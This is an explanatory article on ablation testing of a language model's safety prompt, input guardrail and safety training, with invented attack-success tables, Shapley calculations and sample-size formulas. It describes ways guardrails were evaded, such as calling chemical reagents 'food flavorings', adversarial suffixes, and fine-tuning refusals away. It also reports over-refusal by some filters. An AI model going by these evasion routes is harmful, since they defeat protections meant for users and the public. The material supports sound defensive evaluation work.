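# Measuring what a safety prompt, an input guardrail and safety training each contribute to a deployed language model

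## The three safety layers and what removing one means

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually protect it against misuse in several ways at once. They train it to decline harmful requests (safety training), place standing instructions about what to refuse ahead of every conversation (a safety prompt), and run a separate filter on what users send (an input guardrail). Some also filter what the model writes back. When a system with several of these protections refuses a request for a nerve-agent recipe, the refusal alone rarely shows which protection caused it, or whether another would have caught the request anyway. The usual way to find out is ablation, which means removing or disabling one component, running the same test again and comparing the results.

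### One harmful request, from user to reply

Suppose someone asks a fully protected chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. The input guardrail checks the request first. Mistral AI describes a typical guardrail in *Moderation & Guardrailing*. A classifier gives the request a score between 0 and 1 in each of eleven categories, including criminal activity, self-harm and attempts to bypass the model's safety rules, and the developer sets a threshold for each. If the threshold is 0.1, a score of 0.3 blocks the request. The developer's application then receives an error naming the category, and the user sees whatever the developer chose to display. The model never processes the request, so early blocking also saves the cost of running it, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

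If a request passes the input guardrail, the model receives it along with the system prompt, which the operator writes and users do not normally see. The system prompt cannot block a request by itself; it can only influence the model's reply. A refusal therefore looks the same to the user, a sentence or two declining to help, whether the safety prompt or the safety training was the deciding factor.

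The output guardrail comes last and can withhold a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Most chatbots display text while the model is still generating it, so the guardrail can block a reply partway through. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic advises developers who use its Claude models to discard the partial answer when that happens.

Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that a request to a Claude Fable model that trips the cybersecurity or biology classifiers usually goes to a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice of the switch and an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer. The checks also cover files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

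A tester working from outside can therefore easily credit the wrong layer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself, but the developer receives both under the label "refusal". A separate field usually identifies the classifier responsible, but it can be empty. A tester who overlooks the switch to Opus will also score an Opus answer as Fable's.

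### How training produces refusals

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers do not deliberately teach the model to decline requests at this stage.

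Instruction tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example requests with good responses. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Developers can include refusals among the examples, as xAI did for Grok 4.1. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model learned from demonstrations of appropriate responses to both benign and harmful queries.

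In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then rank several answers to the same prompt. The developers use these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually modeled as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training on many pairs pushes the preferred answer's score above the other answer's. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step.

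In the last step, the language model writes answers to further prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises roughly r − β·KL, where r is the reward model's score, KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the instruction-tuned version, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model optimised hard against it can find poor answers that still score highly.

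If the people ranking responses prefer a refusal to a working recipe, refusals get higher scores and the model produces more of them. Lambert points out that instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce particular text, while RLHF compares whole responses and can also mark some as bad. This makes RLHF useful for teaching a model what to avoid, and safety was one of its early uses.

Several related methods now exist alongside RLHF. Direct preference optimisation learns from preference pairs without a reward model, and Constitutional AI has the model critique and revise its own answers against written principles (both in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026)). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks with checkable answers. Safety training means using any of these methods after pretraining to teach a model to decline harmful requests.

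### Safety prompts and guardrails

A safety prompt is the part of the system prompt that sets out what the model should refuse and how. It can be very short. Mistral AI offered a four-sentence safety prompt that developers could switch on with a single flag. The full text, given in Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt*, includes the sentence "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content." xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed prefix that, on API calls, reminded the model of the company's safety policy.

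Mistral AI reports that its models declined every request in a set of adversarial questions when its safety prompt was on. This is a good result for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed, since the same models might have declined all of those questions without it. The effects of the prompt and training also depend on each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, its pretrained predecessor, when the prompt asked for respectful language. Training had made the instruction more effective, so it is not obvious how much of the reduction to attribute to each. Mistral AI has since deprecated the flag that turns on its safety prompt and recommends guardrails instead.

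The oldest guardrails were lists of forbidden words and phrases, which need little compute but are crude. A list containing "kill" would block "How to kill a linux process", a harmless question that Mistral AI uses to show that its models still answer with the safety prompt on. It would also miss a harmful request phrased in other words. Classifier models, which score a whole passage, have largely replaced these lists. Some newer ones take a written policy and reason about whether the text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for fast-changing or subtle harms, where the quality of the judgement matters more than speed.

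Attacks have also led developers to build guardrails that check the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people could get past Anthropic's earlier filters by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output filter missed this because it had no access to the request. The replacement scores the answer in the context of the request. It also includes a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, so this guardrail is not entirely separate from the model it protects. An experimenter can still switch it off without changing the model.

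### The Grok 4.6 stack

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August of that year, describes all three layers in a few paragraphs. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach the model to turn down anyone who plainly means to do serious harm or commit a crime. System prompts steer it further, towards honesty and away from refusing harmless or hypothetical questions. Then come input and topical filters for child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, along with safeguards specific to cybersecurity. These filters run only "on some deployment surfaces".

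That qualification matters in practice because Grok 4.6 is available through xAI's own interface, a terminal-based coding agent, the Cursor code editor, Microsoft Office add-ins and several third-party gateways, so two customers using "Grok 4.6" may have different protections. On xAI's internal hacking test, run with its standard safeguards, the model complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests and refused 0.0% of benign ones. Both figures measure the model and its safeguards together, so a developer whose route to the model lacks the filters cannot use them to predict its behavior.

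### Two meanings of "base model"

People often refer to "the base model" when discussing where a system's safety comes from, but the term has two meanings. Lambert uses it for the pretrained model, which has been trained to predict the next token but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports how much compute Anthropic's filters use "relative to the base model", meaning a finished version of Claude, including its safety training, without the filters. A clearer name for a finished model without a safety prompt or guardrail is the underlying model.

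"Safety comes from the base model" can mean two things, depending on whether "base model" refers to the underlying model or the pretrained model. If it refers to the underlying model, the claim is that the prompt and the filters add little to what training has already achieved, which anyone able to turn them off can test. The other claim is that the pretrained model already behaves safely before anyone trains it to. This is much harder to believe of a system that simply continues text, though perhaps not absurd. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed certain documents from the pretraining data and got a model that generated less harmful text. Removing a safety prompt doesn't test this second claim. Safety training can't simply be turned off, so the test requires a comparison with a pretrained model or with a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions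 but not to refuse harmful ones.

### Attack success and false refusals

An ablation can compare attack success rates, where the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, disguised or plain, that get a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues measured it on a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack their system. The rate was 0.5% with classifiers on both input and output, and 2% with the input classifier alone. Removing the output classifier therefore raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points on those prompts, with the model and the input classifier still in place. This difference is one of several ways to measure a layer's contribution.

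The attack success rate is not enough to judge a system by, because a filter that blocks everything scores a perfect zero. The second measure is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. The same filter scores 100% on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a similar problem. It withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, designed to block requests about chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These figures only approximate a false refusal rate, because ordinary traffic contains some harmful requests, but those requests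 can't explain such a large difference between the two versions.

Evaluations of guardrails alone often use different terms. Artificial Analysis reports recall, the share of unsafe content a guardrail catches, and specificity, the share of safe content it allows. One minus specificity is the guardrail's own false refusal rate. One minus recall is the share of unsafe content the guardrail misses, which differs from the system's attack success rate because the model may still refuse or answer safely.

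### Why developers want to know

Each layer has a drawback. A safety prompt adds text to every request. Safety training can make a model worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax" and could mostly repair. Guardrails add computation and delay. An input check can often run alongside the model, but an output check may have to hold text back before the user sees it. The filters in the later system of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by screening all traffic with a lightweight check and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Their final system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier they had tried first, and flagged 0.05% of production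 traffic.

Developers also need to know which protections they lose when they run a model outside its vendor's service. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, a set of classification models checks both the prompt and the completion. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately gets only the safety training. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss model card* that developers using its downloadable models may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its own products. It adds that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing requests, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access.

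Measuring each layer also helps a team decide what to work on next. If an input guardrail blocks only requests that the model would have refused anyway, a better guardrail of the same kind will add very little protection, and the team might do more good by reducing the guardrail's false refusals. If the model answers nearly everything that gets past the guardrail, a developer who removes it to save a few hundred milliseconds also removes most of the system's protection.

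## Choosing the configurations and calculating each layer's contribution

The safety prompt, the input guardrail and the safety training can each be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations of one system. Testers rarely run all eight, and their choice matters because the effect of removing a layer depends on which other layers are still active.

The table gives attack success rates for two invented systems, one whose model has weak safety training and one whose model has strong safety training. In configurations without safety training, a helpful-only model replaces the safety-trained one.

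| Active layers | Weakly trained model (invented) | Strongly trained model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Guardrail | 15% | 12% |
| Training | 20% | 1.0% |
| Prompt and guardrail | 12% | 9% |
| Prompt and training | 12% | 0.8% |
| Guardrail and training | 5% | 0.3% |
| All three | 4% | 0.2% |

### Three ways to choose the runs

One design takes four runs, one with all three layers and three with a different layer removed each time. The rise in attack success when a layer is removed is that layer's leave-one-out effect. A deployer can use it to predict what would happen if that layer failed and the others kept working.

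The opposite design tests the bare system, then adds each layer to it on its own, which also takes four runs. The fall in attack success when a layer is added is that layer's add-one effect. Someone with an unprotected model who can install only one layer can use these effects to choose which.

These two designs share no runs, and together they make up all eight configurations. Running all eight is a full factorial design. It gives four effects for each layer, one for every combination of the other two, and so shows how much a layer's effect depends on which other layers are present. Clinical researchers have the same problem with treatments made of several parts. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* proposes splitting a therapy for depression into three components and dividing patients among all eight combinations. Such trials can also need fewer participants,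 since every patient contributes to the estimate for every component. The planners of a five-component HIV trial calculated that they needed 512 participants, against 2,560 for five separate experiments (*Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*). That saving doesn't carry over directly to language models, where a tester can send the same requests to every configuration, so eight runs take about twice as much testing as four.

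Even so, full factorials are unusual. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in a model's input override the operator's. Sixteen of the 19 evaluations estimated components' contributions by removing components or testing them alone, and by the authors' coding only one tested every subset of its layers.

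Several of the others added layers one at a time in a single fixed order, so the contribution they calculated for each layer depends on that order. In the weakly trained system, the three layers together lower attack success by 56 percentage points. If the prompt is added first, then the guardrail, then the training, the prompt contributes 20 points, the guardrail 28 and the training 8. In the reverse order, the training contributes 40 points, the guardrail 15 and the prompt 1.

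### The weakly trained model

Removing the prompt from the full system raises attack success from 4% to 5%, so its leave-one-out effect is 1 point. Removing either the guardrail or the training instead raises it to 12%, an effect of 8 points for each. The add-one effects are much larger: 60 − 40 = 20 points for the prompt, 60 − 15 = 45 for the guardrail and 60 − 20 = 40 for training.

The full system lowers attack success by 56 points, but the leave-one-out effects sum to 17 points and the add-one effects to 105, so neither set divides the total among the layers. A request that two layers would each block on their own counts toward neither layer's leave-one-out effect but toward both layers' add-one effects.

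The Shapley value is a way to divide the 56 points exactly. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to share out the gains of a joint effort. For a system with n layers, the value of layer i is

φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ a(S) − a(S with i added) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other layers, including the empty set. Here s is the number of layers in S, and a(S) is the attack success rate with only those layers active. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the layers in which only those in S come before layer i. With three layers, the fraction is 1/3 when layer i comes first, 1/6 when layer i follows one particular layer, and 1/3 when layer i comes last.

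For the guardrail, the four terms are:

- added first, 60 − 15 = 45 points, times 1/3, which is 15.0
- added after the prompt only, 40 − 12 = 28 points, times 1/6, which is 4.7
- added after training only, 20 − 5 = 15 points, times 1/6, which is 2.5
- added last, 12 − 4 = 8 points, times 1/3, which is 2.7

The guardrail's Shapley value is therefore 24.8 points. The same calculation gives 8.8 for the prompt and 22.3 for training, and the three sum to 56 before rounding.

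The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties that most people would want from a fair division. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable layers get equal shares, a layer that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for two sets of results can be added together. A share can be negative. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent and calculated exact Shapley values. On a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction to plan ahead had a value of −0.029, so on average it made the agent slightly worse. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) does the same for all 16 combinations of four agent modules, using a default version of each module when the tested one is absent.

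The choice of design can change which layer looks better in real systems too. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) measured all eight combinations of three protections for chatbots that look things up in a document store. Layer 1 screens the user's message, layer 2 stops retrieved documents from overriding the operator's instructions, and layer 3 checks the answer. Averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, attack success was 71.4% with no layers and 11.3% with all three. Adding layer 1 alone cut attack success by 27.2 points, compared with 19.6 for layer 2. Removing layer 1 from the full system raised it by only 11.1 points, compared with 15.4 for layer 2. Someone who ran only one of these two four-run designs would therefore rank the two layers in the opposite order from someone who ran only the other.

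### The strongly trained model

The calculations for the strongly trained model use the same formula. Both invented systems are shown here in percentage points.

| Layer | Weak: leave-one-out | Weak: add-one | Weak: Shapley | Strong: leave-one-out | Strong: add-one | Strong: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 20 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Guardrail | 8 | 45 | 24.8 | 0.6 | 58 | 26.5 |
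| Training | 8 | 40 | 22.3 | 8.8 | 69 | 36.1 |

Removing the guardrail from the strongly trained system raises attack success by 0.6 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.8%. The guardrail's Shapley value in that system is about 26.5 points, slightly higher than in the weakly trained system, where removing it raised attack success by 13 times as many points.

Both figures are correct. The Shapley value averages over all six orders. In three of them, the guardrail is added before the safety training, while the model still answers most harmful requests, and it lowers attack success by 58 points (from 70% to 12%) or 41 points (from 50% to 9%). Those three orders account for 26.2 of the 26.5 points. In the other three, the model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, and the guardrail lowers attack success by at most 0.7 points.

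A deployer deciding whether to keep the guardrail needs the leave-one-out effect, because the safety training will stay in place. Out of 100,000 harmful requests like those in the test, the system would give 800 harmful answers without the guardrail and 200 with it. The deployer can weigh the 600 harmful answers the guardrail prevents against its false refusals and delay. The 26.5-point figure would be misleading here, because almost all of it comes from systems nobody proposes to run.

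The Shapley value suits a different purpose, such as summarising in one number per layer how a system got from 70% to 0.2%. It is less useful for planning than it looks. Suppose the deployer worries that customers will fine-tune the model and weaken its safety training. The relevant rates are then 50% with the prompt alone and 9% with the prompt and guardrail, so the guardrail lowers the rate by 41 points. Neither the leave-one-out effect nor the Shapley value gives that number, but anyone with the eight raw rates can calculate it by subtraction.

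### Layers that cover for each other

In the extreme case, two layers block exactly the same requests. In another invented system, attack success is 60% with neither guardrail nor training, and 5% with either or both. Removing either layer alone changes nothing, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that both were worthless. A deployer who then removed both would see attack success rise by 55 points. Testers can detect this redundancy by removing the two layers together. Each layer's Shapley value is 27.5 points, which is a reasonable share of the credit but doesn't help a deployer decide whether to drop one.

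The benchmark in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) runs each attack against the complete defence and again with one targeted component disabled. A rise in attack success shows that the component was contributing, but if there is no rise, the test can't isolate the component's effect, because another check or the model's own refusal may still be blocking the attack. In four of the test suites, every attack succeeded once the component was disabled. In the remaining suites, only 55–80% did, since other checks blocked some of the rest, and the paper does not credit those blocks to the disabled component.

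A single strong layer can hide the effects of the others in the same way. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests three kinds of protection for groups of cooperating agents, alone and combined. On one benchmark, every combination that includes its local checks on inputs and tool calls has an attack success rate of 0.0%, so that benchmark can't measure any further reduction from adding the other two protections.

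Redundancy is one form of interaction, in which one layer's effect depends on whether another is present. The size of the interaction is the layer's effect with the other layer present minus its effect without it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) measures this in a system that answers questions about UK building regulations, after planting false documents in its library. The system has a document filter that removes documents not on an approved list, a check on its stored facts, and an answer check that withholds any answer the cited text doesn't clearly support. Alone, the document filter raised the share of attacked questions answered correctly by 43.5 points. With the answer check active, the filter raised that share by only 14.8 points, so the interaction is −28.7 points.

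Adding the answer check to the other two layers lowered attack success from 1.9% to zero, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 84.3% to 16.7%. The check refused most questions, including ones the system would have got right once the filter had removed the false documents. An ablation that measured only attack success would not have shown this drop. Testers therefore need to fill in the eight-row table twice, once for attack success and once for false refusals or correct answers.

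The second table also helps check the first. In the chatbot study by Ahmed and colleagues, the full system blocked 4.8% of harmless queries, while layers 2 and 3 without the input screen blocked 7.4%. Adding the screen should not lower the rate, because it can only block more queries. The paper attributes the drop to layer 2 leaving fewer attacks for layer 3 to handle, but that does not explain fewer blocks on harmless queries. The input screen passes a warning flag to layer 3, and the figures are hard to reconcile unless that flag changes layer 3's decisions.

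A layer's effect can even change sign when the underlying model changes. Liu added a self-review step to an agent that used tools, and the score fell by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but rose by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The scores come from single runs on ordinary questions, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, they are a reason to repeat an ablation after changing the underlying model rather than reuse the old result.

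### Percentage points, ratios and odds

So far every effect has been a difference in percentage points. Two other scales are common, and they can give different answers from the same data. Relative reduction is the share of successful attacks that a layer eliminates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), so adding an effect on this scale multiplies the odds by a factor.

In the weakly trained system, the size of the interaction between the guardrail and safety training depends on the scale used. The guardrail lowers attack success from 60% to 15% without training and from 20% to 5% with it. In percentage points, its effect shrinks from 45 to 15, which is a large interaction. In relative terms, it eliminates three quarters of successful attacks in both cases, so there is no interaction. On the odds scale, it divides the odds of a successful attack by 8.5 without training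 and by 4.75 with it, so there is some interaction.

The choice of measure can also change which system the guardrail appears to help more. Removing the guardrail from the full system raises the attack success rate by 8 percentage points with the weakly trained model and 0.6 with the strongly trained one, so in percentage points it contributes far more to the weaker system. However, it stops 67% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the weakly trained model and 75% with the strongly trained one. By that measure and on log-odds, it contributes slightly more to the stronger system.

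Within one system, the ranking of leave-one-out effects is the same on all three scales, because every removal is compared with the same full system. Shapley values average over different starting points, so their ranking can change with the scale, as it does for the eight rates published by Ahmed and colleagues. In percentage points, the input screen's Shapley value is 18.1 and layer 2's is 16.5. Using logarithms of the attack success rate, which corresponds to relative reduction, layer 2 is narrowly ahead, dividing attack success by 1.72 on average, compared with 1.70 for the input screen. On log-odds, the input screen leads again. With 284 attacks in the test set, it is sensible to treat the two layers as about equally useful.

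Whether layers are "more than the sum of their parts" also depends on the scale. The paper's abstract makes this claim for the three layers together. The claim is false in percentage points, because the layers together reduced the attack success rate by 60.1 points, while their separate reductions sum to 79.6, which is more than the starting rate of 71.4%. It holds in ratios, because multiplying the three separate effects predicts a rate of 17.3% and the measured rate was 11.3%. It fails on log-odds, where the predicted rate is about 7.9%. Percentage points are usually the right scale for a deployment decision because they convert directly into numbers of harmful answers. Ratios are better for comparing a layer across systems with very different starting rates. Reporting all eight raw rates lets readers choose the scale.

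### When some configurations cannot be run

A customer of a closed model can write the system prompt and turn their own guardrail on and off, but cannot remove the safety training, so they can run only the four of the eight configurations that include it. For the strongly trained example, the results are 1.0% with training alone, 0.8% with the prompt added, 0.3% with the guardrail added and 0.2% with both. From these, the customer can calculate the prompt's effect without and with the guardrail (0.2 and 0.1 points) and the guardrail's effect without and with the prompt (0.7 and 0.6 points), and see whether the two layers interact on this model. These comparisons cover most of what a customer who will never change the training needs to know.

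Customers can't infer how much the safety training contributes. Suppose the prompt and guardrail around a model without safety training let through 45% of attacks instead of 9%. Training's leave-one-out effect would then be 44.8 points instead of 8.8, but the customer's four results would be the same. A low attack success rate with the prompt and guardrail off does show that the underlying model resists these requests without them. If the vendor also runs a filter that customers can't disable, that rate shows only that the model and filter together resist the requests.

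Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 setups around Mistral-7B-Instruct, combining four optional safety instructions with three settings of a filter that read the request and the answer together. The model's weights were the same in all 48, so comparing them doesn't measure what its safety training contributes, and adding more setups of this kind wouldn't help. Switching on all four instructions raised the attack success rate on malware requests from 48% to 50% without the filter and lowered it from 44% to 40% with the filter on its "mild" setting. With 50 requests per test, those changes amount to one request and two, too few to establish an interaction between the instructions and the filter.

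Developers can vary a model's safety training themselves. For example, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on attacks and combined the fine-tuned model with other defences (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

Multiplying the layers' separate effects can give the wrong rate for a configuration that wasn't measured. If the guardrail alone cuts attack success from 70% to 12% and training alone cuts it to 1.0%, independent layers would give 12 × 1.0 / 70, or about 0.17%. The invented table has 0.3%, nearly twice as much. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared estimates of this kind with measurements on a stack of seven safeguards. Estimates based on each safeguard alone were too low for attack success wherever there was enough data to tell, partly because safeguards can fail on the same attacks. The estimate for false refusals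 was 60%, but the measured rate for the full stack was 83%. In the chatbot study the error was in the opposite direction, so there is no standard correction.

Liu, however, concludes that practitioners can assess agent components independently, because a model that added up the effects of five components predicted left-out configurations better than one that also had a term for every pair (R² of 0.87 against 0.75). That conclusion seems too strong for safety layers. The pairwise model had 16 parameters to fit to 32 results, so its poorer predictions may reflect too little data. Also, when attack success rates are near zero, the layers' effects have no room to add up.

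Bounds are safer than point estimates. Suppose a tester of the weakly trained system has run the bare system, each layer alone and the full system, and assumes that adding a layer never makes attacks more successful. The attack success rate with the prompt and guardrail together must then be between 4%, the rate with all three layers, and 15%, the rate with the guardrail alone. Training's leave-one-out effect is therefore between 0 and 11 points. The true figure in the example is 8, but the five runs can't support a narrower range.

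Statisticians also use fractional factorial designs, which run a chosen subset of the combinations, as the HIV trial did. With five components, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations mixes each component's average effect only with the interaction of the other four, which is often small. With three layers, running half of the eight combinations mixes each layer's effect with the interaction of the other two, which can be large for safety layers. For example, suppose a tester runs the weakly trained system with the prompt alone, the guardrail alone, the training alone and all three. Attack success averages 22% in the two runs with the prompt and 17.5% in the two without it, so the prompt appears to raise attack success by 4.5 points. Yet adding the prompt lowers attack success under all four combinations of the other two layers, by 8 points on average. A tester who has only four runs and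 cares about the deployed system does better to remove one layer at a time, and to use any fifth run to remove the two layers most likely to block the same attacks.

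## Choosing the test requests, the scoring and the sample size

An ablation should test every configuration on the same requests, and the choice of requests limits which layers' effects it can detect. A guardrail will appear to add nothing if the model already refuses the harmful requests, and to have no side effects if the harmless requests are obviously harmless. A thorough test therefore needs four sets: plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests with alarming wording, and ordinary traffic.

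### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

Plainly harmful requests mainly reveal the effect of safety training, because a helpful-only model answers most of them and a safety-trained one refuses. If the model is already safety-trained, adding a safety prompt or guardrail can prevent few further harmful answers on these requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, on 100 such requests from the public collection JailbreakBench. With no other safeguard, the model gave harmful answers to only 7% of them. A guardrail blocked 98% of the same requests, but it could have lowered the attack success rate by at most 7 percentage points.

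Disguised requests can get past the safety training, so testers can use them to measure what the safety prompt and the guardrail add. Attack success on the unprotected Vicuna rose to 32% when the attacker added one fixed string of characters to every request, and to 74% when an automated search wrapped each request in fluent sentences chosen to work on the model. The type of disguise also affects how well a defense scores. A filter that detects improbable text blocked every request with the added string and none of the fluent ones, so testing with only one of these sets would have made the filter look either perfect or worthless.

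### Harmless requests and ordinary traffic

Harmless requests with alarming wording show whether a layer reacts to words rather than meaning. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten requests of this kind in ten types, including questions about killing a Python process and buying a can of coke. It also includes 200 contrasting unsafe requests, such as a question about killing a person, to catch models that answer everything. Any of the three layers can cause a false refusal, and comparing configurations shows which one did.

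XSTest has become too easy for many models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all XSTest requests properly. To get harder requests in bulk, they had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, then used a panel of three other models to screen out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also has a separate set of 600 harmful requests.

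Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the requests that pass the screening are harmful. In a set of 80,000 that would be some 1,400 requests, more than the whole hard subset contains. The hard subset was chosen from requests that models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so the mislabelled ones are probably concentrated there. Correctly refusing one of them counts as a false refusal. Reading the requests before using them is a sensible precaution. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench requests along with 214 from XSTest.

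Matched requests are another way to test whether a layer responds to a request's danger or to its wording. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the biological target, which is benign, borderline or dual-use. If adding a safety prompt raises refusals equally for all three types of target, the prompt has made the model more likely to refuse requests on the subject but no better at distinguishing the dangerous ones.

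Ordinary traffic is a sample of the requests users send. Randomly chosen requests produce very few refusals, as Cui and colleagues point out, but this is the only one of the four sets that shows how many customers a layer will inconvenience. Neither this set nor the alarming set can replace the other. For example, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters, tuned to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench.

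### Making the test hard enough

If the system almost never fails with or without a layer, the test can't measure the layer's effect. This floor effect is now common with leading models. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that its standard test of disallowed requests "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacement, a set of difficult conversations representative of real use and built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. A layer's effect in percentage points on such a set won't carry over to ordinary use either.

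Strict grading also produces more failures to study, and Anthropic says it grades conservatively to see more kinds of them. It reports that Claude Fable 5.1, without a system prompt or production filters, gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. The other 5.33% includes an answer that declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Grading this way helps find weaknesses, but in an ablation it would mix a layer's effect on borderline detail with its effect on serious harm. The same configuration refused 0% of the matching harmless requests, so that set could not show whether any change reduced refusals.

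Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest starting with two quick runs on the model without safeguards, one of the attack and one of the harmless requests. They chose Vicuna as their main model because it fails often. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training, even their optimised attack succeeded only about 15% of the time. That model also refused 88% of a sample from OR-Bench with no safeguards added, so no safeguard could raise its false refusals by much.

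A third pilot run, of the full system on about 100 harmful requests, is worthwhile. If nothing gets through, removing a layer may still reveal an effect. If nothing gets through after the removal either, the layer may be ineffective, another layer may be blocking the same requests, or the requests may be too easy to block. Disguising the requests better, or letting the attacker try several times, can rule out the last possibility. A set of requests on which the full system fails perhaps 5% of the time makes it possible to detect a rise in failures without an enormous sample.

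However, testers can bias the result when they look for hard requests. If they keep only requests that got a harmful answer with the guardrail off, the configuration without the guardrail will look worse than it is, because models vary from run to run and some of those answers will have occurred by chance. OpenAI describes a similar problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models could be expected to score low. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing requests with a different model, or with pilot runs whose results they discard, and by finalizing the list before the main test. *RefusalBench* froze its requests before evaluating any model.

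### How many requests

Suppose two configurations have true attack success rates p₁ and p₂, and each runs on its own random sample of requests. The number needed in each sample is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 60% and 40%, the squared term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 94.

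The table applies the formula to several pairs of rates, most of them from the two invented systems in the previous section.

| Comparison | Rates | Requests per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly trained model, prompt added to the bare system | 60% and 40% | 94 |
| Weakly trained model, guardrail removed from the full system | 12% and 4% | 177 |
| Weakly trained model, prompt removed from the full system | 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
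| Strongly trained model, guardrail removed from the full system | 0.8% and 0.2% | 2,200 |
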